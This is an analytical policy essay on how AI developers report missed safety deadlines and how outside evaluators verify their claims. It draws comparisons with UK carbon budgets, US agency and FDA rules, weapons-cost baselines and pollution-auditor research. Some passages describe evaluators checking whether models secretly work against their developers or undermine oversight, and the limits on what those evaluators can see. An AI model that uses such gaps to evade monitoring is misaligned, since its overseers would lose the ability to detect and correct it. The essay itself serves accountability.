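California deliberately left the choice to developers. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), explains that because AI changes quickly, early rules may lock in measures that don't work, while late ones may leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore relies on companies' expertise and makes them disclose evidence that can inform later laws. According to the report, one of the choices California still faces is how much detail to require in safety frameworks. Requiring more would weaken the incentive to write vague frameworks.

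In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules, and they published their proposals on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. These proposals were still recommendations in December 2026. If they became law, a developer that postponed a required safeguard could no longer comply by revising its own policy.

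Congress could limit what the states do next. The federal government tried to override state AI laws through an executive order and other measures, but without a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep stronger rules than the federal ones. The bill's original wording could block California's plans for mandatory testing and wider incident reports before they take effect.

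## How do fixed planning cycles deal with missed targets?

A large developer in California can lawfully postpone a safety target the day before it falls due, because it can rewrite its own targets. Governments have made this harder in some other fields. Under a fixed planning cycle, a body must set, report on and review its targets on a timetable that it can't change alone. The United Kingdom runs its climate policy this way, and the United States applies a looser version to most federal agencies. Two narrower American rules, one for drug studies and one for weapons costs, keep the original date or cost on record after it is revised.

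### The UK's carbon budgets

The *Climate Change Act 2008* requires the government to cut the UK's net greenhouse gas emissions by at least 100% from their 1990 level by 2050, a target known as net zero. Until then, it must stay within a series of carbon budgets, each capping total net emissions over five years. The first covered 2008 to 2012.

Ministers must set each carbon budget by June 30 in the twelfth year before it starts, so the seventh, for 2038 to 2042, was due by June 30, 2026. The House of Commons approved it on June 24 by 238 votes to 94, according to CIBSE Journal's *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042* (2026). The budget allows emissions equivalent to 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, down from 965 million in the sixth, according to the government's page *Carbon budgets*.

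With so much notice, ministers could set ambitious targets and leave their successors to meet them. The Act limits this by requiring ministers to tell Parliament, as soon as practicable after setting a budget, which policies will meet it and when those policies should take effect. Ministers also have to consider the advice of the independent Climate Change Committee and publish their reasons if they set a budget at a different level from the one it recommends.

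A government that is about to exceed a budget can, after taking the committee's advice, borrow from the next one. Section 17 of the Act caps the loan at 1% of the later budget, which then shrinks by the amount borrowed. Suppose emissions in 2033 to 2037 exceed the sixth budget by 20 million tonnes. The government could borrow at most 5.35 million tonnes from the seventh budget, cutting it to 529.65 million, and would still miss the sixth by 14.65 million. An AI developer that extends a deadline doesn't have to make its next target stricter in return.

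The government can also ask Parliament to alter a budget, but the conditions get stricter over time. These are the conditions for the sixth budget:

| Period | What the government can do |
|---|---|
| After June 30, 2021, the deadline for setting the budget | Amend it if significant changes have affected the basis of the original decision, but not revoke it |
| From January 1, 2033 | Amend it only if such changes have happened since that date |
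| After December 31, 2037 | Nothing |

Before any amendment, ministers must obtain the committee's published advice. They can reject it, but they must give their reasons, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the change. The permitted grounds are fairly broad. The Act lists economic circumstances and public borrowing among the things ministers consider when setting a budget, so a deep recession might justify a looser one. Starting work too late probably would not, because nothing outside the government's control would have changed.

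If the UK misses a budget, the government has to explain why in a statement to Parliament, due by May 31 in the second year after the budget ends. The Act sets no fine, but the government must then present policies to make up in later periods for the excess emissions.

Under section 36 of the Act, the committee must report to Parliament every year, normally by June 30, whether or not a target has been missed. The report covers the progress so far, the further progress needed and whether the government is likely to meet its targets.

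### How the UK has performed

The UK met its first three carbon budgets, according to the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026), so the rules on explaining and making up for a missed budget are untested. The fourth budget, for 2023 to 2027, is also going well. It allows 1,950 million tonnes, and the UK used 1,124 million in the first three years. That leaves an average of 413 million for each of the last two years, and emissions in 2025 were already 11% below that average.

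These results don't prove that the Act caused the cuts. Almost half of the reduction since 2008 came from electricity supply, where the UK has stopped burning coal, and some of that might have happened without carbon budgets. The fourth and fifth budgets have also become too easy, because ministers set them before the UK adopted net zero. The committee says the country now has to cut emissions by more than either budget requires to stay on course for 2050.

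The outlook is worse for a stricter promise, made under the Paris Agreement, to cut emissions to 68% below their 1990 level by 2030. The committee graded the government's plans by how likely they are to deliver the remaining cuts.

| Committee's assessment | Share of the cuts needed by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Credible plans | 44% |
| Some risks | 15% |
| Significant risks | 19% |
| Insufficient plans | 4% |
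| Not covered by the government's plans | 17% |

The committee published this assessment about four years before the results are due, early enough for the government to change its policies. Anthropic's log records changes and outcomes but has no comparable assessment of open goals, so readers can't tell whether a goal due in 2027 has a credible plan or is already likely to be missed.

The government has a weaker record of answering the committee on time. Part 2 of the Act, *The Committee on Climate Change*, requires a response by October 15 each year but lets ministers extend the deadline by an order that Parliament can annul. The government's response to the 2022 report, *Responding to the Climate Change Committee's (CCC) Annual Progress Report 2022 Recommendations* (2023), came out on March 30, 2023, 166 days after the usual date. Anthropic's secure-environment target had a shorter delay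 of 138 days. For the 2023 report, ministers moved their deadline to October 31.

A response can also be on time but contain little. The government replied to the committee's 2019 progress report on October 15, 2019, the last permitted day. Chris Stark, the committee's chief executive, said that ministers had "a plan for a plan" in *Committee comments on Government response to CCC's 2019 Progress Report* (2019).

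### Targets for US government agencies

The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 was the first law to require most US federal agencies to set goals, measure their performance and report to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service. Agencies must produce strategic plans with their overall goals, annual plans with measurable targets, and reports on whether they met them, as ACUS's *Government Performance and Results Act* explains.

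Congress made the system more demanding with amendments in 2010. Budget Counsel's *Summary of the GPRA Modernization Act of 2010* (2018) cites a Senate committee's account of the changes. An agency's annual plan must now set clear milestones and identify the officials responsible for each goal, and the agency must post the plan on its website when the government submits its budget. Anthropic's public Roadmap does not identify who is responsible for each goal.

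When an agency misses a target, it owes the public more than a reason. Under the text in Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020), it must explain:

- why it missed the goal;
- its plans and schedule for achieving the goal;
- if the goal is impractical or infeasible, why that is so and what the agency recommends doing.

Suppose a passport office aimed to process 90% of applications within six weeks and managed 75%. Saying that it was short of staff would meet only the first requirement. The office would also have to say when it expects to reach 90%, or argue that 90% is unrealistic and propose an alternative.

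The agency must also publish its actual results for the previous five years, according to Justia's *Sec. 1116*. If the passport office's results were 70%, 72%, 71%, 74% and 75%, readers could see that it had never come close to 90%. But the rule doesn't cover old targets. The office could lower next year's target to 76%, reach it and report a success, and readers would have to look up an earlier plan to learn that the target used to be 90%.

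When goals stay unmet long enough, the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget, has 60 days to send Congress recommendations, according to Budget Counsel's *Title 31, U.S. Code (Selected)*. These can include new legislation, or ending the program or reducing it in the president's budget. This gives agencies a strong reason to take their targets seriously, but also a reason to choose easy ones. Budget cuts could also worsen the problem, since a passport office that is late because it has too few staff won't speed up with less money.

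There is less evidence on how well this system works than on how well carbon budgets work. In September 2021, more than ten years after the amendments became law, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, was still reporting on progress with its recommendations about the system in *Government Performance Management* (2021). Agencies also set their own annual targets, as AI developers do, so a high success rate wouldn't necessarily mean good performance.

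### Drug studies that stay "delayed"

After the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug, the manufacturer may still have further studies to complete, for example of rare side effects. Some are legal requirements, and others are commitments the company has agreed to. Every year, the company reports the status of each study using one of five labels that the FDA set out in the Federal Register (2006).

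| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pending | The study has not started, but it isn't late |
| Ongoing | The study is on or ahead of its original schedule |
| Delayed | The study is behind its original schedule |
| Terminated | The company ended the study early and has not submitted a final report |
| Submitted | The company has completed or ended the study and submitted a final report |

The FDA generally bases a study's status on the original schedule, so a new date doesn't normally remove the "delayed" label. If a company planned to finish recruiting patients by January 2026 and later moved that date to January 2027, the study is still delayed even if recruitment keeps pace with the new plan.

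Under FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*, a study counts as delayed as soon as the company misses the projected date for recruiting patients, even if the final report isn't due for years.

None of the five labels means that the company has done what it promised. The FDA decides that separately, after it receives the final report, and closes the study as "fulfilled", or as "released" if it no longer needs the study.

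A study that is a week late has the same status label as one that is three years late, and the label doesn't show whether the company neglected the study or couldn't find enough patients. The manufacturer's annual report therefore has to include the reasons for any failure to satisfy a commitment.

The rules have not ended delays. In the 2024 fiscal year, 70% of open required studies (1,147 of 1,636) and 80% of open voluntary ones were on schedule, according to RAPS's *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*. Anthropic met a similar share of its targets, 67%, by their original dates. The comparison is rough because the FDA's figure covers only studies that are still open and Anthropic's is based on six targets. Still, a delay rate of about 30% is not unusual, even in an industry whose regulator tracks every study.

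### Why US weapons programs have two baselines

The Nunn-McCurdy Act requires the US Defense Department to notify Congress when the cost per unit of a major weapon rises too far above its approved baseline estimate. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* lists the thresholds.

| Type of breach | Growth over the current baseline | Growth over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
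| Significant | 15% or more | 30% or more |
| Critical | 25% or more | 50% or more |

Crossing either threshold in a table row is enough for a breach. Congress added the original baseline in a defence law for the 2006 fiscal year, because until then the department could avoid a breach by updating its baseline estimate. Suppose an aircraft costs $100 million and its price rises by 14% three times, to $114 million, then about $130 million, then about $148 million. If the department updates the baseline after each rise, no increase reaches the 15% threshold for growth over the current baseline. But the price has grown by 48% over the original baseline, which is well above the 30% threshold.

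The same law restricted when the department could modify a baseline, according to a Senate committee report that Wifcon reproduces. The current baseline is still useful because it shows whether managers are keeping to their latest plan. With both figures, Congress can distinguish a program that was badly planned but is now under control from one whose costs are still rising.

An original baseline for dates would likewise expose a safety deadline that a developer keeps extending by a few weeks at a time.

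Even a good rule depends on accurate figures. In April 2005, the Air Force notified Congress that the unit cost of its Global Hawk drone had risen 18% above the baseline. GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2005) found that the notice understated the increase because it left out $400.6 million. Such an omission can keep a program below the 25% threshold for a critical breach.

A breach does not necessarily end a program. In February 2007, a program to build an amphibious vehicle for the Marines had a critical breach, and its schedule slipped by about two years. The department sent Congress a revised plan that June, and the program continued.

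### One AI target under these rules

Anthropic aimed to finish the first phase of its secure-environment project by May 15, 2026. The company moved the deadline to September 30 and later reported that it had "broadly achieved" the work. Each of the four sets of rules would have treated this differently.

Under the FDA's definitions, the target would have become "delayed" on May 16 at the latest and stayed "delayed" until Anthropic submitted its results. It would then have been "submitted", and someone other than Anthropic would have decided whether the company had fulfilled it.

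The Nunn-McCurdy rules apply to costs, but the same method works for time. Anthropic originally allowed 43 days for the work and took 181, which is 321% over the original baseline and 0% over the current one. The 321% figure makes the delay look worse than it was because the first deadline was so short. The same 138-day delay would add less than 8% to a five-year project, so it is better to publish delays in days.

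Anthropic would have met most of the American requirement to explain a missed goal. It gave its reason on May 5, ten days early, and set a new date. It also expressed doubt that isolated networks were feasible, but did not call the target infeasible.

Anthropic would have found the UK's rules on altering a budget the hardest to satisfy. It delayed the work mainly because its priorities had changed, and it did not say that the facts behind its April decision were different. Its doubts about isolated networks are closer to a valid reason under those rules, because they concern what is technically possible.

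Anthropic wrote in the April version of the goal, which it keeps in its archive, that it might "de-prioritize this project in favor of other work", depending on what it found in Phase 1. In May, it put other work ahead of Phase 1 itself, before it had those findings. An independent adviser might still have supported the decision, but would have had to publish its reasons before the date moved.

Anthropic also didn't have to make up for its delay, whereas a government that borrows from its next carbon budget has a smaller budget for the next period. Anthropic delayed one target to speed up work on the broad security goal, but left the deadline for that goal at July 1, 2027. A similar borrowing rule would have required an earlier date for at least some of the improvements on that list.

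A public entry that combined the most useful parts of these rules could look like this.

| Field | Entry as of October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Promised result | A list of the components needed for a highly secure research environment, with a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines |
| Original date | May 15, 2026 |
| Revised date | September 30, 2026 (announced May 5) |
| Status | Submitted after a delay; no outside decision on whether Anthropic fulfilled it |
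| Slip | 138 days from the original date, none from the revised date |
| Reason | Anthropic moved resources to its broad security goal |
| Delivered | An inventory of controls, and tests of lost productivity in prototype environments |
| Not reported | A finished analysis of timelines |
| Plan for the missing part | None published |
| Wider project | Little work on physical security controls, which were not due in this phase |

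Anthropic has already published nearly all of this information, so the entry would take little extra work. But readers have to piece it together from the archive and the log in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026). The archive's heading lists the project as "Completed September 30, 2026", and the original date appears only further down, in an older version of the goal. The entry would show both dates together and add two things Anthropic left out, the word "delayed" and a list of what is missing.

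The entry is also fairer to Anthropic than one that records only the missed deadline, because it includes the company's notice, its reason and the revised date, which the company met.

### Is AI changing too fast for a fixed cycle?

A developer could object that it can't plan years ahead when its methods may be out of date within months. Anthropic calls AI a "rapidly evolving domain" and says that risk governance should be "iterative". It also admits in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of its early ideas failed, including its hope that its capability thresholds would help create consensus about the risks of AI. If a law had fixed those thresholds for twelve years, companies might have had to keep working towards them.

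The UK's experience partly supports the objection. Its fourth and fifth carbon budgets no longer match its main target, even though climate policy changes far more slowly than AI. Reporting is also slow. The final statement on the budget that ends in December 2027 is not due until May 31, 2029, 17 months later. If a report on an AI safeguard came that late, the company might already have replaced the models that needed the safeguard.

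But a fixed cycle doesn't have to be long. The UK sets its budgets far ahead because power stations, cars and boilers last for many years. AI developers could use a cycle of three months:

1. On a set day each quarter, the company publishes its targets and the grounds on which it may change them.
2. During the quarter, it can revise a target only on one of those grounds, and the original date stays on the page.
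3. On the next set day, it reports on every target, including those that are not yet due.

Reports due on the 15th of January, April, July and October would have made a modest difference for Anthropic in 2026. The July report would have listed the secure-environment target as delayed. The October report would have given results for the three targets that had just come due, four days earlier than Anthropic gave them. The larger benefit would have been regular updates on the goals due in 2027. A developer that publishes no dates would have to change much more.

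A fixed cycle of this kind would not stop a company from responding to an urgent problem, because the rules limit only how the company changes its public record. If a company discovers in the middle of a quarter that one of its models can break into other companies' systems, it should move engineers to that problem at once, even if that means missing a published target. The engineers would start work the same day, and the company would report their previous project as delayed.

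A company could also exploit the grounds for revision. Something significant happens in AI almost every month, so it could nearly always find an event to justify a new date. The UK reduces this problem by having the committee publish its advice before Parliament votes on an alteration. This takes time, but the Act has a faster procedure for urgent cases. Once a budget period has begun, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland get one month instead of three to comment on a proposed change. For an AI target, an adviser could get a week to comment.

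Frequent reporting has drawbacks. Anthropic found in 2024 that evaluating its models every three months led to rushed tests. However, updating the status of five goals is far less work than testing a model for dangerous abilities, and the staff who manage the projects should already know most of what they need to report. If the public treated every delay as a scandal, companies could also set easier targets to avoid a "delayed" label, but readers can use the FDA's figures to see what rate of delay is normal.

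The objection is therefore a good argument against setting detailed AI safety targets a decade in advance, but a weak one against keeping the original date on record or reporting on a set day. The harder problem is that a developer can control its own timetable. Anthropic, for example, publishes Risk Reports at set intervals, but it chose the intervals and can change them. By contrast, to get 16 more days to respond to the committee in 2023, UK ministers had to make an order that Parliament could annul. An AI developer's cycle would be fixed in the same sense only if its timetable were set by law, or by an agreement between several companies that none of them could amend alone.

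## What does independent verification add?

Independent verification lets people outside the company see the evidence behind a developer's report and reach their own conclusion. This matters because a report can meet a fixed timetable and still be wrong. The value of verification depends on what the verifiers can see, what they can publish and whether they can refuse to endorse a claim they doubt.

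| Type of check | What the assessor sees | What the assessor can publish | What the assessor can refuse to endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring public documents | Published policies and reports, sometimes with answers to a survey | Anything, without the company's permission | A weak policy, or a claim with no public evidence |
| Reviewing a company's report with confidential evidence | The report, internal documents and answers to questions | A review, after the company has checked it for secrets | The report's conclusions or the reasoning behind them |
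| Embedded evaluation | Internal systems, unreleased models and staff | Its own findings, with redactions | The company's claims, and practices it never reported on |

Groups that score public documents are free to publish harsh verdicts, but they depend on what companies choose to disclose. For example, OpenAI wrote in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside groups had tested early and final versions of its o3 model. A scorer can look up the results in OpenAI's system card but can't find out whether those groups asked for tests that OpenAI refused.

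A reviewer with access to confidential evidence can catch false statements, but usually only by checking a report the company wrote against documents the company selected. An embedded evaluator can also look for problems the company missed or left out, but depends on the company's continued cooperation.

### METR's review of a Risk Report

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, because the model could not replace even an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. Those tests could no longer rule out the danger, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees.

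METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines this argument. The review began on March 6. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, summaries of its follow-up conversations with respondents, an internal review of the report, and some results from its monitoring of whether AI was speeding up its research. The two teams could discuss the material in a shared Slack channel. METR also drew on an earlier review, in which Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions.

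METR assessed five of Anthropic's main claims. It agreed with four and was uncertain about the other, but found significant problems in the reasoning behind three of the five. METR relied on evidence from elsewhere to accept that the risk was very low, including its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion.

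Many of its objections concerned the survey:

- The lowest answer that employees could give to the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each saw a 45% chance would have given the same answers as sixteen who saw a 1% chance.
- The survey's introduction told employees that Anthropic would use it to rule a danger in or out, and one table asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this could nudge them towards underrating the model.
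- Five of the 16 initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic followed up with those five, which might have pressed them to revise their answers downwards. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

METR also disputed the argument's logic. A model could speed up AI progress enough to be dangerous without fully automating research, for example if it ran every experiment while people chose the direction of the research.

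METR's most useful finding for readers of self-reports was an error in Anthropic's claim that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with the company that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question after the follow-up, so the accurate result was 15 of 16, with one answer missing. The error favoured Anthropic, and nobody relying on the public report could have found it.

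Anthropic was expected to correct that sentence and to add the word "modest" to its description of the technical improvements the survey asked about. METR wrote an updated review that assumed both changes and dropped the two related objections. It recommends that readers use the original review, which assesses the report as METR first received it. Neither correction added evidence for Anthropic's argument, and METR still found the evidence inadequate in its updated review.

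Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but didn't use it, and it made no redactions. It had also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR published both versions on May 8, nine weeks after starting the review, which was too late to influence the launch of Opus 4.6.

### Confidential evidence and public trust

METR had much more access for its next review. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, interviewed staff, and had data on training, computing power and unreleased models.

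METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An outside reviewer can accept a company's overall conclusion and still dispute how close its models are to a dangerous level.

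Readers can't check most of the evidence for this judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed what it could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were redacted because they are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up their own development, which would increase the risk.

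The public therefore has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. Apollo Research defends this kind of arrangement, arguing that an outsider who sees sensitive material and reports only the conclusion can make a developer's claims more credible without revealing its secrets. That works if the outsider is competent and has no reason to please the company. A review by one of the company's own models doesn't meet these conditions, even if its criticism is sharp, as Claude's was in the review Anthropic included in its August *Risk Report* (2026).

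### When the RSP calls for outside review

Anthropic's RSP requires outside review of a Risk Report only in certain circumstances. Under version 3.2, in force since April 29, 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review and approve the company's choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic. The company must also brief the Trust regularly.

The Trust approves the reviewer, which makes it harder for managers to pick a lenient one, though they still propose the candidates. A request is weaker than an order, and Anthropic does not promise in its summary to grant every request.

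Reviews so far have covered only parts of a report. METR reviewed the section on automated research in both the February and August reports, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic and wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, cites two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on October 5, early in the negotiations that followed. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports.

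Ten days later, Anthropic published its terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly object | None named |
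| Third | Much like an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

The tiers partly defeat the purpose of outside evaluation, because a first-tier evaluator that finds something embarrassing needs the company's permission to publish it. Anthropic says it needs time to build a working relationship with new evaluators, and that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its current review.

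Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company encourages its staff to treat them like colleagues who work on alignment risks. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or, in general, model architectures, though Anthropic aims to share architectural details that matter enough to the assessment. The six work separately from METR's other researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

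Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing the content. This is a clear improvement on the spring review, when Anthropic could have blocked the whole document.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference matters a great deal for verification. Anthropic chose METR and let it in voluntarily, whereas a bank can't choose its examiner or end the arrangement, because the examiner works for a public authority.

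### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR fits this description fairly well. It says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, and it planned to fund its embedded work itself. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

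Anthropic has closer commercial ties to Accenture, the consulting company it named on September 18 as its first embedded evaluator. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, and that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly. The two companies had already announced a joint business group in December 2025, along with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude.

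On the day of the September announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that a "meaningfully independent" evaluator should have no other significant business with frontier developers and should accept no payment that depends on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the first condition. Its contract may satisfy the second, but even with a fixed fee, a firm that hopes for more work has a reason to avoid upsetting its client.

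Anthropic defended direct payment by citing the urgency of the work, and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It did not set a date for that change.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own agreements on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz describe what each assessor will examine.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
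|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some publication |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, its monitoring systems | METR sets its own priorities within that run; only preliminary agreement on the later assessment |
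| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's tests of alignment after training | Part of the first phase |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits what Apollo can verify. The two agreed on the claims, models and periods that Apollo would assess, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. One of the four claims is that models have not tried to undermine oversight during internal use. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. The same rules apply to redactions, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

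Goodfire's role is closer to consulting, since its main readers are the people whose work it examines. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining shows some independence, but Goodfire also has a reason to stay on good terms with a client that might want to buy it.

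### The dispute over Altman's pledge

Sam Altman pledged in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment and give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Critics argue that the November agreements fall well short of that pledge.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. She objects that the assessments are very narrow in scope, that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's statement "an awkward overpromise"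 that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can ask for official confirmation of what they learn informally. The company also says it is sharing some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

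The critics are right about the wording, because most employees can read internal messages and aren't limited to speaking with approved colleagues. But OpenAI's assessors may see more than an ordinary employee does in the areas they examine, such as source code and unfinished versions of models. The pledge, as these reports describe it, had no date, so it is unclear whether OpenAI has broken it or is still working towards it, and the company can call the agreements a "first phase" indefinitely.

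Limits on contact with staff matter because employees are often the only people who know about a hidden delay. The day before Anthropic published its terms, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

The terms at the two companies differ most on this point.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and practices | Four agreed claims about models undermining oversight |
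| Contact with staff | Company encourages staff to share information | Approved staff; others only with OpenAI's involvement |
| Use of what staff say | No special rule announced | Needs official confirmation or independent evidence |
| Information withheld | Customer data, privileged material and usually model architecture | Anything too difficult, risky or commercially sensitive to share |
| Redactions | Narrow categories; METR can object in public | Confidential information; Apollo can explain the effect |

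OpenAI said its agreements also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it signed in September 2026 with Anthropic and other companies. Anthropic summarises the relevant promise as a pledge to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators", while OpenAI describes it as agreeing to independent assessments of its safety controls.

Under either description, a company could keep the promise by paying one firm to inspect one safeguard and write a private report. The accord is also voluntary, so a company would not break the law by failing to hire an auditor. Illinois, by contrast, will require yearly audits from 2028.

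### What happened when the chemical industry regulated itself

Other industries have tested how much such promises achieve without outside checks. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry's main trade association created the Responsible Care program. From 1989, members had to commit to principles and practices for health, safety and the environment. The program had no explicit penalties for members that didn't follow them.

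*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members did better than other chemical companies, using public records of toxic emissions from more than 3,600 facilities between 1987 and 1996. It adjusted for differences such as facility size and the harmfulness of the chemicals. Companies with higher emissions for their industry were more likely to join. After the program began, members as a group reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members.

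This doesn't prove that joining made companies worse, because members and non-members may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. But it is good evidence that signing a safety commitment is a weak predictor of what a company then does. King and Lenox could make the comparison only because federal law already required facilities to report their emissions. No similar public data exist for the security of model weights or the quality of misuse monitoring, so the same weakness in an AI accord could go undetected for longer.

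### The Gujarat experiment

Outside auditors don't solve the problem if they have a reason to please the company. The Indian state of Gujarat requires certain industrial plants to submit yearly reports from private pollution auditors, and plants normally choose and pay their own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules.

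| | Normal rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund, at a fixed rate |
| Who checks the auditor | No systematic check | Another team repeats a random sample of measurements |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year |

Under the normal rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Independent measurements showed that 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the limit.

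The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules reported more truthfully under the new ones, which suggests the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character. The plants also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the variation between plants. The largest polluters made most of the cuts.

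The researchers changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked all at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Pollution auditors also have an easier task than AI evaluators, because a second team can check a reading by measuring the same chimney, whereas two competent evaluators can study the same model and disagree about whether its risk is low.

Still, the Gujarat experiment is a reason for caution about arrangements like Accenture's, in which the developer both chooses and pays its assessor. Anthropic does not pay METR, but it still chooses its evaluators. If METR became too critical, Anthropic could favour others in future, though ending a public partnership would itself attract attention. None of the published terms includes random repeat checks by a second team. The pooled funding that Anthropic favours for the long term would bring its system closest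 to the one that worked in Gujarat, particularly if the fund also chose the evaluators.

### Does anyone check the dated targets?

No evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI has a published assignment to check whether the company met its dated safety targets. OpenAI's four assessors study models and monitoring. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and stated that it had not tried to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies (METR, 2026).

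The closest thing to such an assignment is in Anthropic's announcement about Accenture. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that embedded evaluators could "verify that it is keeping its safety commitments". That could include the Roadmap, but the company also said that the details were still being worked out. METR's right to publish findings on Anthropic's practices would let it examine the goals too, if it chose to.

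A risk review doesn't replace checking whether a company met its targets. METR's conclusion that a model can't yet automate research, for example, doesn't show whether Anthropic finished its data retention report. The risk from today's models may be low even though a company is six months late with a safeguard for next year's models, and a company could meet every target while its models become more dangerous than its plans assumed.

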